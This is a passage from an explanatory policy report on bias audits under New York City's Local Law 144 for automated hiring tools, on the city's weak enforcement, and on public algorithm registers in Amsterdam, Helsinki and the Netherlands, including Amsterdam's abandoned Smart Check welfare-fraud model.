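Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that a tool can have equal impact ratios under New York's rule and still disadvantage either group, depending on the employer's cutoff score, which the audit ignores. The writers all worked at Holistic AI, a London company that has since produced a fifth of the audit reports Gerchick and colleagues found, so they had a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check their argument. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve around an average of 50, but group A's are more tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with 15 for group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so both have an impact ratio of 1 under New York's rule.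 If the employer sets the cutoff at 60, about 2% of group A and 25% of group B succeed, and group A's ratio is 0.09. If the cutoff is 40, about 98% of group A and 75% of group B succeed, and group B has the lower ratio, 0.76.

Real scores are less extreme. Filippi and colleagues obtained data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. The data included the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median with those at the cutoff, once for sex and once for ethnicity, making twenty comparisons. In sixteen, the results under the four-fifths rule were the same for every group. In one, a disparity appeared only at the median, and in three, only at the cutoff. For example, one model's ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cutoff.

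The median's record of sixteen out of twenty is fairly good, but the conditions were favorable. The cutoff of 50 was in the middle of the scale, and the researchers had not expected much difference. An employer with a very high cutoff has more reason to worry about relying on the median.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements for New York's measure. Let r(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a share p of all applicants. New York's measure is r(0.5). The first alternative is the average of r(p) over every value of p from 0 to 1. The second is the share of those values for which r(p) is at least 0.8, or roughly the chance that a randomly chosen cutoff would satisfy the four-fifths rule. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average is 0.83, which looks acceptable, but only 65% of possible cutoffs satisfy the rule. These measures are harder to explain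 to a job applicant than a comparison at the median. They are also unnecessary, as Filippi and colleagues acknowledge, when an employer always uses one known cutoff, since the auditor can calculate the ratio there.

They also concede that the median was an improvement on DCWP's first draft, which compared the groups' average scores. In the recruitment data, comparing averages understated the disparity in all four of the disputed cases. For Black candidates under the same model, the ratio was 0.84 using averages, 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cutoff.

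### Applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded

Applicants often decline to give their sex or race, and some employers never ask. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found that 83% were missing this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

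To see how much the gaps could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group might really have had. Suppose the tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants have no recorded sex or race. At one extreme, all x belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them. At the other, all x belong to it and the tool selected every one. The true rate lies between these limits:

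s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose the earlier example, in which the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, also had 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, if none were selected, and as high as 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, if all were. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, while the published ratio is 0.8. The range can be much wider for small groups. One of the invented audits in DCWP's rule has 41 Native American applicants, of whom the tool selected 18, and 250 people of unknown sex or race. The published ratio is 0.85, but the same method gives a range from 0.12 to 1.78.

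When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because all the missing applicants to a job are unlikely to belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%. Even this figure assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group in question. If it selected them at the same rate as everyone else in their group, the published ratios would be correct. The two percentages therefore measure how much uncertainty the missing data creates, not how many tools discriminate.

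DCWP does not let auditors guess missing demographic data, for example by inferring race from surnames. This avoids one source of error but leaves the data incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also publish how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, which the employer already knows. If the tool selected nine of the 20 unidentified people in the example, at most 11 rejected women and at most nine selected women can be missing from the count. This narrows the possible range for the women's ratio from 0.67–1 to 0.72–0.90 without guessing anyone's sex.

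### Pooled records and test data

An auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool has assessed. Many employers hire too few people to produce a meaningful sample, so DCWP allows the auditor to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool before.

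Pooling can make a disparity disappear, as in this made-up case:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each employer has a gap that breaches the four-fifths rule, but the combined audit shows perfect equality. A combined audit can also understate serious gaps at a few employers when it includes many others with slight ones.

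Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in the records of pymetrics, a vendor that had applicants play online games to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. The records covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, so it would not prompt an investigation under that rule. The company's own researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

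Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. After correcting for the false positives expected from running hundreds of tests, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, compared with 17.6% before the correction. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. Had the models recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most favored group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although about one in six positions had adverse impact.

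The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, and are not audits under it. They come from one vendor with an unusual kind of test, and many of the applicants lived outside the United States. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers also do not know whom the employers hired, or whether any of the disparities was illegal. But the data do show that a vendor can have acceptable ratios overall and poor ones in many of the jobs it screens for. New York's rule allows an audit to report only the overall figure, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that DCWP's worked example appears to merge several employers' records in this way.

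Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in audits that different companies had posted for hiring tools made by HireVue, a large vendor. They thought the audits from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on some of the same analyses. The rule allows this, but a person applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the company's audit concerns JetBlue.

Where there are too few historical records, an auditor can use test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool. DCWP has set no standard for test data, in order "to allow for flexibility", and asks only that the summary explain where the data came from and why the auditor did not use historical data. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined used test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to race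 or sex, so in a large enough sample they will produce ratios near 1. Another used test data that gave every group an identical selection rate. Audits like these may comply with the law, but they show almost nothing about how the tool treats real applicants.

### Whether a simple measure is better than none

A defender of the law can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer these audits to none. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, describes Local Law 144 as one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. The calculations follow federal guidelines that employers have used since 1978. They require only a list of applicants and outcomes, so they work for a résumé scanner, a video interview or a set of games, and vendors don't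 have to reveal their code. A more elaborate audit might be better, but a small employer might not be able to afford it. DCWP describes its requirements as a minimum, and auditors can add explanations or further calculations.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. A single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools are biased. The audits still give applicants, journalists and investigators somewhere to start, and most of these figures would probably have stayed private without the law.

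The claim that the audits are uniform is the weaker part of the defense. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, because it compares each group with the most successful one. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, chose the comparison group differently when it combined data. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the legally required date on which the employer began using the tool. Figures from two employers may therefore mean different things.

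A simple measure can also do harm if people mistake it for proof that a tool is unbiased. Because the city set no pass mark, some auditors invented their own. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. An applicant who sees such a verdict may be less likely to complain than one who has seen no audit.

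Most of the fixes would keep the arithmetic just as simple. Auditors could calculate the ratio at the employer's real cutoff, publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown sex or race, and separate the results by employer and position wherever there are enough people. Employers or their vendors already hold most of the records this would require. Wanting a cheap, uniform measure is therefore a good reason to use impact ratios, but not to use the median as the cutoff or to pool data without limit.

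But a more revealing audit might make employers less willing to collect the data it depends on. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings could discourage companies from asking applicants about race. New York's rules already make it easy not to ask, because an employer with too little demographic data for a proper audit can use test data instead.

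## Whether employers obey New York's hiring law and the city enforces it

Few employers have published the audits that Local Law 144 requires, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law. The city did little to find out in the first two years of enforcement. The department responsible has had a new commissioner, more money and more staff since the start of 2026, so its future enforcement may differ from its early record.

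### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as job applicants would. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. After an hour of training, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and then emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

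The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers, or 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, or 3%. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

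The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The results are therefore weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The list also included employers the researchers already knew had posted audits, so 5% is probably too high for employers in general.

Many of the documents were hard to find. Students often gave up looking for an audit report, after clicking through 19 pages on average. Employers put the reports in page footers, FAQs, and collections of privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports turned out to be audit reports. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

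### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues did not accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is missing but outsiders cannot call that a violation, because they cannot tell whether the law applies. The employer is in fact either complying or not, but the public does not know which.

The problem comes mainly from the test of how much weight a tool's output carries, under which two companies can use the same product and only one of them may need an audit. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing, and some are more innocent than others:

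| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post its audit summary |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
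| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but applicants have no way to check.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate a true compliance rate, meaning the share of covered employers that comply. The 18 employers that published audits would be nearly all of those covered if the law applied to only 20 of the 391, but fewer than one in ten if it applied to 200.

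Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion over whether the law applies. They also want employers to submit their audits to one public collection. A city could go further and require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such a system, which would make a missing declaration a violation that anyone could see.

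### What auditors saw

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked poorly. The sample is small, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the city's draft rules, so they were not neutral. But auditors see tools and companies that never appear in a public search.

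Several auditors blamed the law's definition of the tools it covers. The researchers read 46 public comments on the city's rules and found that vendors had pressed for a narrower law. Civil society groups had often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but DCWP kept it. One auditor said the "first hurdle" was often a client asking whether an audit was a good use of resources.

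Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law binds employers, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, but vendors often hold the records an auditor needs. Auditors said that some vendors worried about releasing proprietary or sensitive data, and that some nondisclosure agreements blocked access to records. Some clients said they could not be biased because they did not collect data on sex or ethnicity.

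Even a published audit may not comply with the law. Auditors said that some in their field still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which DCWP forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because the country's population is evenly split. Some employers had another in-house department do the audit and called it independent. An auditor pointed out that it would be easy to select only the records that "would give stellar results".

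According to Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken its report offline before the students began their search. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

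An employer with a bad audit has a financial reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. If the chance of a fine is one in a hundred, the expected cost of hiding the audit is at most $5,475 a year. Publishing the audit would give rejected applicants and federal investigators evidence they might not otherwise see. The city could reduce this incentive by checking more employers, and the federal government could reduce it by promising not to use published audits against the companies that paid for them.

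### The larger count

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Thirty-one organizations, including some vendors, had posted the reports. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten firms. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the comparison suggests a gap in compliance but doesn't prove it.

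Yearly renewals were also hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues had 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13. Some of the other 12 organizations may have stopped using their tools, which would make a second audit unnecessary.

Wright and colleagues report that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, although their own count of nine low ratios out of 386 works out at nearly 98%. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios. For example, if ten audits have 20 ratios each, and five of the audits have one low ratio, then 97.5% of the ratios are above 0.8 but half of the audits contain a low one.

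Wright and colleagues found nine low ratios across 13 reports, so the number of reports with at least one low ratio could be anywhere from one to nine. Gerchick and colleagues' result also depends on what is counted. When they counted an audit's results by sex and by race as separate sets, only 23% of the sets had a low ratio. These figures don't show what share of tools in New York are biased, because employers with bad results are less likely to publish them.

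### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. To test the system, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of calls at 12, which would mean that nine did not get through. The test is too small to give a precise failure rate, but a working system should not lose that many. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,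 NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The same blog post reports two real complaints in two years. A better phone line would probably have brought in more, but complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. An applicant can make a well-founded complaint only by knowing that the employer used a tool, that the tool influenced the decision enough for the law to apply, and that no valid audit exists. The applicant would learn of the tool from the required notice, but an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send one.

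DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that DCWP neither used its "Enforcement Workbook" for these decisions nor consulted the city's technology office, although both were available.

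All 32 companies had already published audits, because DCWP took their names from the work of Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply and gave the city no information about the thousands that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not allow DCWP to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did.

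Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Even so, DCWP's own testimony supports much of the criticism. In June 2025, six months before the Comptroller published the review, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received many complaints.

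### What the department promised

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first argument is weak because, given null compliance, the department would have seen little evidence either way unless it asked employers how they used their tools.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to make complaints easier to file and track, train staff across its divisions, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It also promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could show how much weight an employer gives to a score.

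But DCWP would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it might look at some of them. Employers that had published nothing would therefore still face little risk of enforcement, even as those that had published a flawed audit came under closer scrutiny.

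Soon afterwards, Sam Levine, who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech a week before he appeared at an October council hearing on AI and work, as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

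Local Law 144 relies on disclosure. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) rejected disclosure as the answer to large imbalances of power and called for clear rules that a regulator can enforce. Levine's examples included nearly $5 million that DCWP had recovered from Uber and two other delivery companies for underpaying workers, and nearly $2 million for workers at Taco Bell, Dunkin' and Theory whose employers had violated scheduling rules.

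These cases suggest that New York can enforce rules against large companies when a violation is easy to establish. A delivery worker can compare a payment with the legal minimum, and the company has records of each trip. The hiring law gives an applicant nothing similar to check. So the law's poor record is better evidence against its design and the city's early choices than against city regulation in general.

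In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, where residents could complain about systems used in hiring, housing, credit and city services. Supporters presented it as a response to gaps in enforcing the hiring law, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Another measure, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how automated tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change what private employers must do.

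### Whether the law failed

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. The law has clearly worked badly as a way to help applicants choose where to apply. Trained students struggled to find the documents, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant. The law's defenders can point to other benefits. One auditor compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

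The law created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. Some auditors also help clients organize their data or reduce any bias found. One said the work had made clients think about how they use AI and put basic information about their systems in writing. These accounts come from people who sell audits, but a company plausibly learns something from its first audit even if it never publishes the result.

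The law has more clearly succeeded in producing public data. Researchers now have the audits in a common format, and these data have revealed many of the law's weaknesses and can help other governments avoid them. But employers sometimes made the data less useful by replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

The claim that the law led employers to abandon hiring tools has less support. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to for New York jobs. Others may have done the same without saying so. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the tools, because a hurried recruiter may be more biased than the software.

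Local Law 144's influence on later state laws is also hard to establish. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. Since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to give notice about AI in employment decisions and prohibited its discriminatory use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). That ban goes further than New York's law, which sets no pass mark for bias audits. National Law Review (2026) discusses Connecticut's SB5, a broader AI law, as part of the same movement. New York may have encouraged these states, but they could also have been responding to the spread of AI hiring tools. Hearing records or borrowed wording would be better evidence of influence than dates.

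### What would show an effect on discrimination

The published audits cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, but some of the later audits seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others mixed old and new records. Many did not specify whether the tool had changed. A rise in the average ratio could also mean that employers with bad results had stopped publishing.

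A better study would compare similar jobs inside and outside New York, before and after July 2023. Suppose the impact ratio for Black applicants to a group of national employers was 0.80 in both New York and Boston before the law, and two years later was 0.88 in New York and 0.85 in Boston. If the two cities would otherwise have changed at the same pace, the extra 0.03 in New York would be an estimate of the law's effect.

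The study would have to follow jobs rather than tools, because an employer that stops using the software disappears from the vendor's records but still hires people. It would also need to record who got interviews and offers, since a fairer score does little good if recruiters ignore it. It could underestimate the law's effect if a vendor responded to the law by improving its product for every customer, because applicants in Boston would benefit too.

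Researchers could also send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and compare the replies. This would measure the combined effect of software and recruiters without anyone's cooperation, but it would not work well for tools that require a video interview or a game. For those, researchers would need records from vendors or employers. The pymetrics records end before enforcement began, so similar records from later years would make a before-and-after comparison possible.

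## What algorithm registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York have changed

Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York all publish lists of the algorithms their agencies use. The lists have led some officials to examine their software more carefully, but there is little sign that residents or watchdogs have used them to change a system. In the best-documented case, Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model in 2023, and a pilot and a politician's doubts influenced that decision more than the register did.

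### The first registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers together in September 2020, with help from the company Saidot. According to Amsterdam Smart City, visitors could read a short overview or a more detailed description of each system and send the city feedback.

Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted five entries in Helsinki's register and three in Amsterdam's. Helsinki's were mostly chatbots that answered questions about city services. Amsterdam's were a system that checked parked cars, one that used keywords in complaints about public space to send them to the right department, and one that estimated the likelihood that someone was illegally renting a home to tourists.

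Each city decided what to list and described its own systems. The registers left out anything that another public body or a private company ran in the city. Amsterdam, for example, listed a crowd-monitoring experiment but not the face-recognition trials the police were running in the same places. Neither register covered welfare or law enforcement, where Cath and Jansen thought algorithms did the most harm. Two entries disappeared from the front page of Amsterdam's register in 2021 without a clear reason. One was a system for checking that people kept 1.5 meters apart during the pandemic.

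The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers within a month of their launch, hoping they would help people see AI as an ordinary public utility. He expected the cities to add more systems easily and argued that officials would make better choices because "someone may be watching". Cath and Jansen replied that people had been watching for years. Activists and lawyers had recently won a court case against a national system for detecting welfare fraud, even though the government had disclosed little about how it worked. A voluntary register would probably have left that system out. Cath and Jansen feared that lists of harmless software would become "ethics theater", which reassures the public without protecting anyone.

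Both sides had only eight register entries to examine, so they were mostly making predictions. Floridi was right that the registers would grow, and Cath and Jansen were too pessimistic about what cities would disclose, since Amsterdam later registered its own welfare-fraud model. The claim that officials make better choices when they are watched has been harder to confirm.

### The Dutch national register

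The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 in response to a scandal in which the tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one on January 1, 2025, which reduced the city's costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a survey that found 34 registers in the European Union.

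The national register had 1,450 entries on June 5, 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The interior ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year. Agencies added about 27 entries a month from January to May, and continuing at that pace would be just enough to meet the target.

Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28, but about 150 of the 342 Dutch municipalities had none. Some of these are small and may use few algorithms, but that is less likely to explain why Maastricht and Zwolle, which had joined the register, had published nothing. Still, coverage has improved since an earlier study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

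Only 41 entries described high-risk AI systems. Another 653 described "impactful" algorithms, and the remaining 757, just over half, were in neither category. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025), the government had promised parliament that the register would include at least all high-risk algorithms in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether 41 is nearly all of them or a small fraction, because there is no complete list to compare it with. This is similar to null compliance under New York's hiring law.

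Some cities may not have a complete list either. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom used the Dutch freedom of information law to ask the country's ten largest municipalities for documents about their algorithms. Only Nijmegen replied in full within the four-week legal limit, according to the group's report *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025). The group judged the cities' inventories to be poor. It also found that cities often used their most complex and invasive algorithms on people receiving benefits, residents of "problem neighborhoods" and teenagers. It wants the law to require registration of high-impact algorithms. Parliament had discussed this but not legislated by December 2025.

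The agency that uses an algorithm also writes its register entry, and nobody independent has to check it. The Dutch standard has four sections, covering general information, responsible use, how the algorithm works, and metadata. Peljto and colleagues point out that it has no separate field for training data. A newer standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, has one, but cities adopt it voluntarily.

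In *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Janssen (2023) measured how completely agencies had filled in their entries when the register held about 160 algorithms. About 55% of all fields were empty. Amsterdam left 61% empty and Utrecht 83%. The field for describing a human rights assessment was empty in 98% of entries.

Janssen also tested whether dates, email addresses, web addresses and types of algorithm were in the right format, and no field scored above 24%. The test seems to have counted blanks as errors, which lowered the scores. The web address was missing from 89% of entries and correct in 9%, so most of the addresses that agencies did provide were correctly formatted. There were also real mistakes, such as an entry in which an agency denied using the national population register in one field and described using it in the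 next.

The register is now about nine times as large, so these figures may be out of date, but blank fields are still common. In spring 2026, one page of the Algorithm Register listed ten of Amsterdam's systems, and seven of the entries included no impact assessment. One of those seven was for face-comparison software that the city was using and had itself classified as impactful. Readers can't tell whether the city skipped the assessment or just left the field blank. The interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently agencies complete their entries.

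### Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications Amsterdam should investigate. It is unusually well documented because Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on real applicants through a public records request. They described it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center.

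Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records or visit someone's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. When the city began designing the Smart Check model in 2019, it hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more errors. It predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

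The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, whether they had received benefits before and how many addresses they had on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity. They also chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain.

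The city considered a model fair if it wrongly flagged about the same share of applicants for investigation in each group, such as Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

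The developers tried to correct the model by giving less weight in training to past applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made significant errors, and more weight to those with a Western nationality. The new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate. In internal tests, it also seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

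In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and a caseworker also reviewed them. The model flagged more people for investigation instead of fewer, and it was no better than a caseworker at choosing them. It was also biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The reporters found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

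Some staff wanted to continue testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that a pilot that showed "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What the register contributed

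Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the register in spring 2023, after building, testing and correcting the model. By then, people had been raising objections for more than a year. The Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in fall 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

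Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway. City council members learned about the project only in March 2023.

The register therefore came too late to influence the design, and there is no evidence that a reader of the entry persuaded the city to stop. The city found the first bias in its internal test and learned from the pilot that the correction had failed. Groot Wassink was certainly worried about criticism, and the city may have tested the model so carefully because it expected to publish the results. But Dutch politicians already had good reason to fear a biased welfare algorithm, since the national government had resigned over the childcare scandal in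 2021.

The entry, titled Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* in an automatic English translation, is more detailed than many others. The city marks the algorithm as "impactful" and "out of use", with an end date of September 2023 and no start date. The entry lists a data protection assessment, with a link, as well as a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

The city then explains why it investigates some applicants and how the model would help. It stresses that the model is only advisory. One employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, a second investigates it, and a third decides whether to grant the benefit. The data include the applicant's citizen number, address, housing situation, income, assets and previous benefits. The city says the model uses 15 data points but does not list them all.

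The entry does not explain why the city stopped using the model. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after ending the pilot, but it still describes the pilot as under way. According to the entry, the model treats most groups more equally than current practice does and is better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The pilot's results contradicted both claims. A resident who read only the entry would probably conclude that Smart Check had worked.

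A register of algorithms also can't show whether people do the job more fairly than software would. After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some registration compulsory. Article 71 creates a public database of high-risk AI systems, including many that public bodies use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system before that use begins, and they may not use one that is missing from the database. Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a section that the public cannot see.

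The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU database will also be narrower than the Dutch register, which covers simple algorithms as well as AI. The European Commission's guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of techniques that do not count as AI. Peljto and colleagues cite concerns that simple scoring systems could escape registration even if they do serious harm. Amsterdam and Leiden, for example, once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that rated welfare applicants partly on their education, neighborhood, sex and whether they had children. A city could perhaps use a similar scorecard without having to enter it in the EU database.

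### New York's yearly reports

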